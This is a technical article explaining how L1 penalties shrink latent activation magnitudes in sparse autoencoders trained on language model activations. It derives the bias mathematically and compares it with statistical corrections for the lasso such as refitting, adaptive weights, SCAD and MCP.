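# Activation shrinkage from L1 sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders

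## Sparse autoencoders and the two jobs of the L1 penalty

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few parts that a person can hope to understand. For each part, the autoencoder outputs a number that measures how strongly that part is present. Under the training method that prevailed in 2023 and early 2024, these numbers are systematically too small, a bias called activation shrinkage. The cause is a term in the training objective called the L1 penalty, which researchers added to keep the number of parts low but which also penalizes the strength of each part.

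### Writing an activation vector as a sum of directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, its state at each token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model common in this literature, the vector that passes from one layer to the next has 512 entries. Individual entries in activation vectors are rarely interpretable on their own. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

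The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script", and the hypothesis gives each feature its own direction in the space of activation vectors. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so if the model uses thousands, they must overlap a little. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are present on any one token. On this picture an activation vector x is a constant plus a short sum of directions, each multiplied by a strength:

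x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The number of directions m is much larger than the number of entries in x, and on any given token almost all the strengths f are zero. The approach's usefulness need not depend on superposition. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if part of the model's computation took some other form.

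Finding the strengths is the hard part. With 512 known numbers and thousands of unknown ones, a great many combinations fit x equally well, and only the demand that few strengths differ from zero narrows them down. Finding the best fit with a limited number of directions is NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows an exact method that stays fast as the problem grows. A sparse autoencoder settles for an approximation. It learns the directions from data, together with a one-step rule for estimating the strengths:

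f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant vector c from the activation, multiplies by a matrix W, adds a bias b, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result is m non-negative numbers, one for each of the autoencoder's hidden units, which are called latents. The number a latent outputs on a given input is its activation magnitude. The second line is the decoder. Each column dᵢ of the matrix D is the decoder direction of one latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its latent's activation magnitude, with c added back.

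Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of this form on about 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, using from 512 to 131,072 latents. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simpler version in which D is W transposed and there is no constant c. This difference doesn't affect the shrinkage bias, because both groups trained with the same kind of loss.

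### Why the loss contains L1

The standard loss for one activation vector is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term of the training loss is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all activation magnitudes multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ makes the activations sparser and the reconstruction less accurate.

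The loss also requires every decoder direction to have length 1. Otherwise, training could halve every magnitude and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The constraint also puts the magnitudes on a common scale, because fᵢ is then the length of the vector that latent i adds to the reconstruction.

Researchers mostly care about how many latents are active, rather than the sum of their magnitudes, because a person can read a list of twenty active latents but not a list of ten thousand. The set of latents active on an input is its support, and the size of that set is L0, which papers usually report as an average over many inputs. A penalty of λ times L0 would target this count directly, but ordinary gradient training cannot use it. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how the loss changes when that parameter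 changes very slightly. When a latent's magnitude moves from 3.0 to 2.9, the count of active latents stays the same. It drops by one only when the magnitude reaches zero, so the slope is zero wherever it exists.

The L1 penalty has a usable gradient. Lowering an active latent by a small amount lowers the penalty by λ times that amount, whatever the latent's magnitude. Training therefore pushes every active latent down steadily, and those that contribute little to the reconstruction end at exactly zero. Substituting L1 for L0 long predates sparse autoencoders. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes it as the classical convex relaxation of the L0 problem, meaning a smoother problem that stands in for an intractable one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) notes that L1 provides a gradient, which L0 does not, but penalises magnitude as well as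 lack of sparsity.

### Detection and estimation

The encoder's output fᵢ indicates both whether a latent is present on an input (fᵢ is above zero) and how strongly (the value of fᵢ). Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call these the encoder's detecting and estimating roles, and observe that the L1 penalty is necessary for detection but introduces unwanted bias into estimation.

Detection needs some pressure toward sparsity, as an experiment by Cunningham and colleagues shows. They measured how many components of an activation they had to edit to change a model's answer by a given amount. They needed fewer edits with their sparse latents than with principal components, a standard non-sparse decomposition. When they retrained with the penalty set to zero, this advantage disappeared.

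The same pressure harms estimation. Suppose a vector's reconstruction needs two latents, with correct magnitudes 3 and 5. Lowering each magnitude by 0.5 leaves the number of active latents at 2, so nothing has become sparser, but their sum falls from 8 to 7. This lowers the penalty and makes the reconstruction slightly worse. Training will keep lowering the magnitudes as long as the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises, even where a perfect reconstruction was available. In the simplest example from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, with one latent, a correct magnitude of 1 and λ = 1, the loss is lowest at a magnitude of 1/2.

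The ReLU adds another difficulty, which *Jumping Ahead* illustrates with a toy example. Before the ReLU, a latent's value is high when its feature is present and low when the feature is absent, but low values are not always negative. Some small positive values therefore pass through, and the latent fires when it should not. Lowering the bias b pushes these values below zero, but it also subtracts the same amount from every correct activation. Because a single bias sets both the threshold for firing and the offset of the scale, this type of encoder must trade off fewer false activations against more accurate magnitudes, and a penalty on activity favours fewer false activations.

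### Judging a reconstruction

L0 and the support describe detection only. All the magnitudes of an autoencoder could be half of what they should be, and neither would change. The shortfall appears in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation vector that the output misses:

e = x − x̂

The reconstruction error e includes shrinkage, features for which the autoencoder has no latent, and whatever a slightly misplaced decoder direction fails to capture. A large error therefore does not prove shrinkage. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends keeping e in the edited vector when an experiment edits a latent inside a running model. Inserting the reconstruction without e would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the reconstruction error.

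How much the error matters to the model is a separate matter from its length. Researchers commonly measure it by splicing: they run the language model with x̂ in place of x and record its loss, that is, how badly it predicts the next token. Loss recovered puts the result on a scale between two reference points, the loss of the untouched model and its loss when zeros replace the activation:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

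A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%. The run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, with 4,096 latents, scored 79%, and their run with 131,072 latents scored 94.5%. Magnitudes that are too small lower the score, which is why *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) rejects the view that shrinkage is merely cosmetic.

The percentages overstate an autoencoder's quality more in some parts of a model than in others. In an appendix to the conference version of *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call zeros too poor a baseline and warn against using this scale to compare different parts of a model. In their figures for Gemma-7B, a Google model, the original loss is 2.54. Replacing the output of one early MLP sublayer with zeros raises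 the loss to 2.78, while doing the same to the residual stream, the running total to which every sublayer adds, raises it to 16.15. An autoencoder whose reconstruction raised the loss by 0.1 would therefore score about 57% at the first site and over 99% at the second.

### How the problem got its name

The word "shrinkage" comes from statistics. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed fitting linear regressions under a limit on the sum of the absolute coefficients. He named the method the "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", which includes both effects of the penalty. On a set of prostate cancer data, the lasso kept the same three predictors as an older method, subset selection, but gave them smaller coefficients. Tibshirani considered this an advantage, since a little bias can make predictions more stable. The tradeoff looks worse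 in an autoencoder, where the coefficients are themselves the measurement. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues drew wide attention to L1-trained autoencoders in the autumn of 2023. In February 2024, Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, called the bias "feature suppression" and noted its connection to the lasso. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues returned to the term "shrinkage" later that year, and most papers since have used it.

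### When the magnitude matters

Interventions on a model depend directly on latent magnitudes. To ablate a latent, Bricken and colleagues subtract its magnitude times its decoder direction from the activation vector, so if the magnitude is too small, some of the feature remains. They also "pin" a latent at the highest value they have observed for it and watch how the model's text changes, and shrinkage lowers that value. Cunningham and colleagues patch an activation by shifting it along a decoder direction by the difference between a latent's magnitudes on two sentences. If the latent is active on both sentences, equal shortfalls cancel, but if it is active on only one, the shift is too small. Splicing a whole reconstruction into the model introduces the errors of all the active latents at once, and Wright and Sharkey advised correcting the scale before using reconstructions this way.

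Other measurements depend only on whether a latent fires. These include L0, feature density (the share of tokens on which a latent is active), and the count of dead latents, which never fire. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features, scores each latent as a yes-or-no classifier. Any output above zero counts as a detection, and the score reflects how often detections and true occurrences coincide. Halving every activation magnitude would not change any of these results. The penalty can still affect them by pushing a weak feature's latent to zero, so that the feature goes undetected.

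Shrinkage can affect how a researcher interprets a latent, depending on the method. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. Of the tokens that activate the latent, 81% are Arabic script. The share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its activation exceeds 5. A researcher who looks only at the strongest examples will reach the same interpretation with or without shrinkage, provided shrinkage preserves the order of the examples. Using a fixed cut-off is less safe, since an activation of 5 may not mean the same thing in autoencoders with light and heavy penalties.

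*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) removes magnitudes entirely by training autoencoders whose latents output only zero or one. This made the latents easier to interpret, but it increased reconstruction error and produced more uninterpretable latents that fired extremely often. When the interpretability scores were adjusted for firing frequency, ordinary autoencoders scored slightly higher.

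There is also direct evidence that models can store information in activation strength. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with nearly all their weights at zero, which let them trace individual computations by hand. In one of these models, the magnitude of one of the model's own channels encodes how deeply a list is nested, and a later attention head compares that magnitude with a threshold to choose between one closing bracket and two. An autoencoder that detected such a feature perfectly but understated its strength would give the wrong depth.

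## Why the penalty subtracts a constant from each active latent

With a fixed decoder, the L1 penalty lowers a latent's magnitude by exactly λ/2 when it is the only active latent, whatever its true strength. When several latents are active, the reduction also depends on the angles between their decoder directions, and in some arrangements the penalty makes one latent's magnitude too large.

### One latent

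Take an activation vector that, apart from the constant vector c, is exactly g times a single decoder direction of length 1. The correct magnitude is then g. If the latent outputs a instead, the loss is

(a − g)² + λa

Its slope with respect to a is 2(a − g) + λ, and the loss is lowest where this slope is zero:

a = g − λ/2

The squared error (g − a)² is flat at a = g, so reducing a slightly from there adds almost no error, while the penalty falls by λ per unit of reduction. The error rises faster as a decreases, and at a = g − λ/2 it rises as fast as the penalty falls, so the total loss is lowest there. If g is below λ/2, this value is negative, and because a latent can't be negative, the best output is zero.

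Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. It subtracts a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that soft thresholding gives the optimum for any number of latents whose decoder directions are mutually perpendicular. In that case, the squared error splits into one term per latent, so each latent's activation can be optimized separately. Every latent that stays active adds (λ/2)² to the squared error, however strong its activation is.

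Subtracting a constant shrinks small activations by a larger fraction than large ones. With λ = 1, the constant is 0.5, so a latent with a true value of 10 is reduced by 5%, to 9.5. A true value of 2 is reduced by 25%, and a true value of 0.4 becomes zero. Wright and Sharkey, who worked out the one-latent case in their post on feature suppression, used settings that give a realistic scale. They divided the squared error by n, the number of entries in the activation vector, which changes the loss to (a − g)²/n + λa and the subtracted constant to λn/2. For Pythia-70M, n is 512, and they set λ to 0.002, so the constant is 0.512. A true value of 5 becomes about 4.5, and a true value of 0.5 becomes zero.

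How often the feature occurs makes no difference to this calculation. If the feature is present on a share p of tokens and the latent outputs zero on all the others, the average loss is

p × [(a − g)² + λa]

The factor p multiplies both the error and the penalty, so it does not change the location of the minimum. Rare and common features of equal strength should therefore shrink by the same amount, but Wright and Sharkey's measurements did not support this prediction.

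Because the threshold applies to each latent separately, the loss also depends on how a model spreads a property over directions. When λ = 1, a component of length 5 along one decoder direction keeps 4.5 of that length. If the same component is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, its strength in each is 0.5, which is exactly the threshold, so none of it survives. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for components spread at random. With the same length and penalty, at most about 5% of the expected squared length survives over 400 directions, and about 0.3% over 900. They use the result to explain why a latent that seems to track reasoning may really track a recurring word such as "wait". The word has a direction of its own, while the more varied part of the reasoning falls below the threshold. They describe their model as stylised. Shrinkage also doesn't account for all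 of the loss, since they prove a similar limit for a rule that keeps the K largest coefficients at full size. Requiring sparsity is therefore enough to remove much of a widely spread component.

### Several latents at once

Decoder directions in a real autoencoder overlap. Fix the support, and let D hold only the decoder directions of the active latents and a their magnitudes. The loss is

‖x − c − Da‖² + λ(a₁ + … + aₖ)

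Setting the slope to zero for every active latent gives

Dᵀ(x − c − Da) = (λ/2)1

where 1 stands for a list of k ones. The left side is the dot product of the reconstruction error with each active decoder direction. At the optimum, then, the error extends by exactly λ/2 along every active direction. This is the general form of the constant, and it holds whatever the angles. The loss of magnitude that goes with it does depend on the angles:

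a = a* − (λ/2)G⁻¹1

Here a* is the vector of magnitudes that would fit best on the same support with no penalty, which a refit computes. The matrix G = DᵀD contains the dot products between active decoder directions, which are the cosines of the angles between them because each direction has length 1. If all the directions are perpendicular, G⁻¹1 is a vector of ones and every latent loses λ/2, as before.

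Duan, Soussen and colleagues (2011), in *A sufficient condition on monotonic increase of the number of nonzero entry*, derive the same relation for the lasso as a rate of change. While the support stays the same, each coefficient changes linearly with λ, with a slope determined by G⁻¹. The slope changes only when a coefficient enters or leaves the support.

Two active latents with cosine ρ between them each lose (λ/2)/(1 + ρ). With λ = 1:

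| Cosine between the two directions | Loss of each latent |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 |

Lowering the magnitudes of two active latents by the same small amount moves the reconstruction along the sum of their directions. If the directions are similar, the sum is long, so the reconstruction error grows quickly and the optimal reduction is small. If the directions are partly opposite, the two changes nearly cancel in the reconstruction while the penalty still falls by the full amount for both latents, so these pairs shrink the most.

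Small positive overlaps between latents reduce the shrinkage more when more latents are active. With twenty active latents whose pairwise cosine similarity is 0.1, each activation shrinks by only 0.17 at λ = 1, about a third of what it would lose if the latents were perpendicular.

### Latents that come out too large

An entry of G⁻¹1 can be negative, in which case the penalty raises the corresponding latent's magnitude. Suppose the first of three active directions has cosine 0.6 with each of the other two, which are perpendicular to each other. With λ = 1, the first latent gains about 0.36 and the other two lose about 0.71 each. If the unpenalised magnitudes are 2, 3 and 3, the penalised ones are about 2.36, 2.29 and 2.29.

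The first latent's activation increases because it can partly replace the other two at a lower L1 penalty. One unit of it covers 0.6 units along each of the other two directions, so it replaces 1.2 units of activation while adding only 1 to the L1 norm. The replacement leaves some reconstruction error, since the first direction also points elsewhere, but up to a point the reduction in the penalty outweighs that error. In this arrangement, the first latent's activation is inflated once the cosine between its direction and each of the other two exceeds 0.5.

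Even here the sum of the magnitudes falls, from 8 to about 6.93. The sum always falls when the set of active latents is fixed, because G⁻¹ is positive definite, which makes the sum of the entries of G⁻¹1 positive. The same algebra shows that the reconstruction, measured from c, is always shorter than the unpenalised fit. In the example, its length drops from about 6.0 to 5.4. Any single latent is likely to shrink too, but this is not guaranteed.

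Statisticians found this exception in the lasso. *Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) defines a "positive cone condition", which requires every entry of G⁻¹1 to be positive for every possible support. *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (2007) notes that the lasso's coefficient paths are monotone when this condition holds, so raising the penalty never makes a coefficient larger. Perpendicular directions satisfy the condition, but real data may not. The main example in *Least Angle Regression*, medical measurements of 442 diabetes patients, violates it.

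An autoencoder with thousands of latents has too many possible supports to check each one. Duan and colleagues give a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. For k > 2 directions, no coefficient can grow with the penalty if every cosine between them is at most 1/(2k − 3) in size. For 20 active latents the limit is 1/37, or about 0.027. Random directions in 512 dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.044 in size, so the guarantee rarely applies. Inflation is still unlikely to happen by chance, because it requires a latent's cosines with the other active latents, each weighted by the other latent's entry in G⁻¹1, to add up to more than 1. For 20 random directions, that sum is typically only about 0.2 in size. Inflation is more likely among learned directions for related features, which overlap more than random ones do.

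Refits of trained autoencoders are consistent with this downward bias on average. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that activation magnitudes in ReLU autoencoders tended to rise when refitted without the penalty, and in an experiment by Bal the mean increase was nearly a quarter.

### From the formula to a trained encoder

The calculations so far find the best magnitudes for one input at a time. A trained autoencoder does no such search. It computes every magnitude in a single step, and the ReLU makes that step resemble soft thresholding. With a bias of −λ/2, a latent outputs

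max(w·(x − c) − λ/2, 0)

where w is the latent's row of the encoder matrix. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and w equals the latent's decoder direction, this is exactly the optimum. Goroshin and LeCun (2013), in *Saturating Auto-Encoders*, pointed out the equivalence well before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models: a ReLU with an encoding bias behaves like a one-sided "shrink" function, another name for soft thresholding. On images, they learned nearly identical features with the two functions.

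Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the whole encoder this way from the proximal gradient method, a standard procedure for finding the best sparse magnitudes for one input. The method starts with every magnitude at zero. Each round takes a step that reduces the reconstruction error, then applies the soft threshold. A ReLU encoder performs only the first round, with trainable weights and biases in place of the method's fixed ones. Zhu and colleagues note that one round gives only an approximate solution, and that an encoder with several rounds could be more accurate but would need more computation.

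The first round can be far from the optimum. For example, if two decoder directions have cosine 0.5, their correct magnitudes are 3 and 5, and λ = 1, then the activation's dot products with them are 5.5 and 6.5, because each direction also picks up half of the other's contribution. Subtracting λ/2 leaves 5 and 6, while the true optimum is about 2.67 and 4.67. Training can correct this case by tilting the encoder's rows away from each other until the overlap cancels, but no linear map from 512 numbers to several thousand can cancel the overlaps among all the latents at once.

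Autoencoders differ from classical sparse coding, the older method of learning a set of directions together with sparse magnitudes, mainly in how they compute the magnitudes. Sparse coding optimises a separate set of magnitudes for each sample, as described in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015). An autoencoder uses one matrix and one bias per latent for all inputs, so its magnitudes are a compromise and may not fall short by exactly the amount the formula gives.

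A trained encoder may not subtract exactly λ/2. The need to suppress false activations may push a latent's bias well below −λ/2, which adds to the shortfall. When a feature's strength is nearly constant, the encoder can also scale the activation instead of subtracting from it. For example, if the true magnitude is always 5 and λ = 1, the encoder can reach the optimal 4.5 by subtracting 0.5 or by multiplying by 0.9. Both solutions fit the training data equally well, but they would give different results for a stronger or weaker instance of the feature.

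Training also moves the decoder, which the derivations held fixed. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and always occur together, each with strength 1. Two latents need a total magnitude of 2 to represent them, but a single latent that points midway between them needs only √2. The L1 penalty therefore favours the merged direction even before any magnitude shrinks. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note more generally in their paper on gated autoencoders that an autoencoder trained with L1 may have learned suboptimal encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling its activations would not correct.

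### The scale loophole

These results all depend on each decoder direction having length 1. Without this constraint, training could shrink the encoder's outputs and lengthen the decoder directions to match, which would push the penalty toward zero even if no latent switched off.

The one-latent calculation shows what this would do to shrinkage. If the decoder direction has length r, the latent contributes ra to the reconstruction, and the loss is (ra − g)² + λa. The optimal contribution is

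ra = g − λ/(2r)

At r = 1 the shortfall is λ/2, and at r = 10 it is a tenth of that. Growing the decoder would therefore eliminate the shrinkage, but it would also lower the threshold below which a latent switches off by the same factor, removing the pressure toward sparsity. The unit-length constraint preserves that pressure, but it also preserves the shrinkage.

Goroshin and LeCun met the same ambiguity and removed it by resetting their decoder directions to length 1 after every ten training steps. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length at 1 in their language-model autoencoders, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues did the same for simplicity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also mention that lengths could instead be allowed to vary up to 1. This should make no systematic difference to performance, because a shorter direction needs a larger activation to make the same contribution and so incurs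 a larger penalty, which favors lengthening the directions of useful latents to 1. Directions that stay short can then reveal latents that contribute little.

In April 2024, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues described a different solution in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They let the decoder directions take any length and multiplied each magnitude in the penalty by the length of its direction:

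λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

Shrinking the encoder and growing the decoder now leaves every term of the penalty unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore call it the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty in *Jumping Ahead*. Conerly and his co-authors considered it the most important change to their training since *Towards Monosemanticity*. With their new setup, which also changed the initialisation and training schedule, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training.

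The shrinkage is unchanged. A latent's contribution to the reconstruction has length a = f‖d‖, so the loss for one latent is still (a − g)² + λa, and the optimum is still g − λ/2. The same substitution works for many latents, with G holding the cosines between decoder directions as before. After training, Conerly and his co-authors divide each direction by its length and multiply the encoder weights and bias by that length, which gives an equivalent autoencoder with unit-length directions. Their note still lists shrinkage among the things to improve. Various other penalties add less for each additional unit of magnitude.

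In Anthropic's results for the MLP layer of a one-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from about 100 to 20 and the total magnitude from 17.2 to 7.1. The average magnitude per active latent roughly doubled, from 0.17 to 0.35. This increase is not evidence against shrinkage, because a heavier penalty removes weak latents from the average.

### The length of the input

Because the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, the fraction each latent loses depends on the length of the activation vector. Doubling the vector doubles every g but leaves λ/2 unchanged, so each surviving latent loses half the fraction it did before. Activation vectors can differ greatly in length across layers and models, so the same λ can cause mild shrinkage at one layer and severe shrinkage at another.

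Some groups correct for this in the data or in the loss. Conerly and his co-authors multiply the whole dataset by a single number so that the average input length is √n, and suggest λ = 5 as a default. A latent that is active alone then loses 2.5, while the average input length is about 23 for a model with 512 entries per vector and 64 for one with 4,096. Shrinkage is not necessarily milder in the larger model, because if the number of active latents grows in proportion to n, their typical magnitude stays the same and each loses the same share. In their standard autoencoders for Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead divide the squared error by n and by the average input length, so the subtracted constant scales with the average input length.

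Published values of λ are consequently hard to compare. Each convention has its own constant:

| Loss for one activation vector | Amount a lone latent loses | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| error + λ × sum of magnitudes | λ/2 | Ma and colleagues; Anthropic, on rescaled inputs |
| ½ × error + λ × sum of magnitudes | λ | Duan and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues |
| error / n + λ × sum of magnitudes | λn/2 | Wright and Sharkey |
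| error / (n × average input length) + λ × sum of magnitudes | λn/2 × average input length | Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B |

In this table, "error" is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. A coefficient of 0.002 can give a constant of 0.001 under the first convention and 0.512 under the third.

Both corrections use an average over the dataset, so neither evens out the differences between individual tokens. If two tokens activate the same latents in the same proportions, but one token's activation vector is half as long, that token's latents lose twice as large a fraction of their activation, and the weakest may not fire at all.

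## How statisticians correct the same bias in the lasso

The lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty. An ordinary regression explains n observed responses, the vector y, by a weighted sum of p predictors, the columns of a matrix X. It chooses the weights, or coefficients, that give the smallest squared error. The lasso minimises

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ(|β₁| + … + |βₚ|)

For one activation vector and a fixed decoder, the autoencoder's problem has the same form as the lasso. The activation vector minus the constant c corresponds to y, and each of its entries counts as one observation. The decoder directions are the predictors and the activation magnitudes are the coefficients, although a regression coefficient can also be negative.

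When the predictors are perpendicular and have length 1, the lasso applies soft thresholding with threshold t = λ/2, so a coefficient of 100 loses as much as a coefficient of 1. Tibshirani contrasted this with ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and multiplies every coefficient by the same factor.

Collecting more data does not fully solve the problem. With more observations, a statistician can use a lighter penalty relative to the squared error, but the penalty must still exclude irrelevant predictors. Zou (2006) proved in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* that these two requirements conflict. If λ grows slowly enough for the coefficients to converge at the best possible rate, the probability that the lasso selects exactly the right predictors does not approach 1 as the sample grows.

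### Refitting the selected variables

The simplest remedy is to let the lasso choose the predictors and then estimate their coefficients again by ordinary least squares, without the penalty. Meinshausen's relaxed lasso, from 2007, makes the correction adjustable. As *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008) explains, it considers the same sets of predictors as the lasso but controls selection and shrinkage with separate parameters. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, use a simplified version that blends the two fits:

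β_relaxed = φ β_lasso + (1 − φ) β_refit

Setting φ = 1 gives the lasso and φ = 0 gives the full refit. The lasso coefficients equal the refit coefficients minus (λ/2)G⁻¹s, where s lists the signs of the selected coefficients, so φ is the fraction of this difference that remains. Meinshausen's original method reruns the lasso on the selected predictors with a smaller penalty, and *Generalized Ridge Refitting for the Lasso and Prediction Improvement Bounds* (2026) notes that this second run may set more coefficients to zero.

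Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, studied the full refit, often called post-lasso. They proved that its error falls at least as fast as the lasso's as data accumulate, and that it has less bias. This holds even when the lasso omits some relevant predictors, since it tends to omit only those with small coefficients. If the lasso selects all the relevant predictors and few others, the refit's error falls strictly faster.

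Belloni and Chernozhukov's simulations used 100 observations and 500 correlated predictors, of which 5 mattered. When the 5 coefficients were very small, the refit and the lasso did about equally well, and at intermediate strengths the refit did much better. When the coefficients were strong, discarding the smallest lasso coefficients before refitting helped, because a plain refit restores every selected coefficient to full size, including those of predictors that the lasso selected by mistake. Their preferred rule drops the smallest coefficients as long as the refit keeps at least half of its improvement in fit over the lasso.

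Refitting only the predictors that the lasso selected cannot recover one that it left out. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) raises this objection to the relaxed lasso, which inherits the lasso's selection errors. *Some sharp performance bounds for least squares regression with L₁ regularization* (2009) proposes a second stage that keeps all the predictors available but lifts the penalty from those selected in the first stage, so a relevant predictor that the first stage missed can still enter.

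### Weights that spare large coefficients

Shrinkage can itself make the lasso select the wrong predictors. Suppose three relevant predictors have correlations of −0.4 with one another, and an irrelevant fourth has a correlation of 0.25 with each of them. Shrinking the three relevant coefficients leaves part of their contribution in the error, and the irrelevant predictor correlates with this remainder. The lasso admits a predictor once its dot product with the error reaches λ/2. In this example, the remainder alone gives the irrelevant predictor a dot product of at least 1.25 times that threshold, whatever the signs of the three coefficients. Reducing λ lowers the dot product and the threshold in the same proportion, so it does not keep the irrelevant predictor out. This example belongs to a family that Zou constructed to show that the lasso can fail to select the right predictors even with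 unlimited data.

Zou's remedy, the adaptive lasso, gives each coefficient its own penalty. It starts from an initial estimate β̂, for example ordinary least squares, and replaces the L1 penalty with

λ(|β₁|/|β̂₁| + … + |βₚ|/|β̂ₚ|)

or with the same expression using some positive power of the initial estimates. A predictor with a large initial coefficient now pays little per unit, and one with an initial coefficient near zero pays a great deal. As the sample grows, the weights on irrelevant predictors go to infinity while the others settle at finite values. For fixed weights the problem is still convex, meaning that it has no inferior local minima in which an algorithm could get stuck. Existing lasso software can solve it after dividing each predictor by its weight.

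The method depends on its initial estimate. Least squares has no unique solution when there are more predictors than observations, so the initial estimate must then come from another method. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem because they have more latents than an activation vector has entries.

### Penalties that flatten out

A penalty whose slope falls to zero as the coefficient grows also avoids shrinking large coefficients, and it needs no preliminary estimate. Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, asked for three properties of an estimator: large coefficients should be nearly unbiased, small ones should become exactly zero, and the estimate should change continuously with the data. The L1 penalty provides only the last two. Hard thresholding, which keeps every input above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest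 to zero, provides the first two but is discontinuous. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.499 gives 0 and one of 0.501 gives 0.501.

Fan and Li's own penalty, the smoothly clipped absolute deviation (SCAD), has all three properties. If the loss uses half the squared error, the L1 penalty that produces a threshold t has a slope of t everywhere. SCAD has the same slope for coefficients of magnitude up to t. Its slope then declines steadily to zero at a × t, where a is a constant that Fan and Li set to 3.7. Beyond that point, the penalty stays constant.

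Zhang (2010), in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*, proposed a penalty known as MCP, whose slope starts to decline immediately. At a coefficient of size θ the slope is t − θ/γ, until it reaches zero at θ = γt. For a single input z between t and γt, with γ above 1, the best estimate is

θ = (z − t)/(1 − 1/γ)

This is the soft-thresholded value scaled up, and it equals the unshrunk value at z = γt. As γ goes to infinity, MCP approaches the lasso.

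The following outputs are for single inputs and a threshold of 0.5. For perpendicular predictors, a full refit after the lasso gives the same outputs as hard thresholding. The adaptive lasso uses weights of 1/|z|, and a penalty constant of 0.25 puts its threshold at 0.5, so its output is z − 0.25/z.

| Rule | Input 0.4 | Input 0.8 | Input 1.2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft thresholding (lasso) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.50 |
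| Hard thresholding (lasso, then refit) | 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| SCAD, a = 3.7 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 3.00 |
| MCP, γ = 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 3.00 |
| Adaptive weights | 0 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 2.92 |

All five rules select the same inputs. For the input of 3, every rule except soft thresholding gives a fairly similar output, and the rules differ most on the weaker inputs. A continuous rule must output nearly zero just above the threshold, so it understates inputs there, even if it reproduces strong ones accurately. Only hard thresholding avoids this, but its output jumps at the threshold.

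Flattening penalties are not convex. The squared error curves upward in each coefficient while the penalty curves downward, and where the penalty curves more strongly, the loss can have several local minima. This is most likely among nearly parallel predictors, because exchanging one for another barely changes the error. To reduce this problem, Zhang gave MCP the smallest maximum downward curvature of any penalty that starts with slope t and is flat beyond γt. His algorithm follows a single continuous path of solutions from a very heavy penalty down to none.

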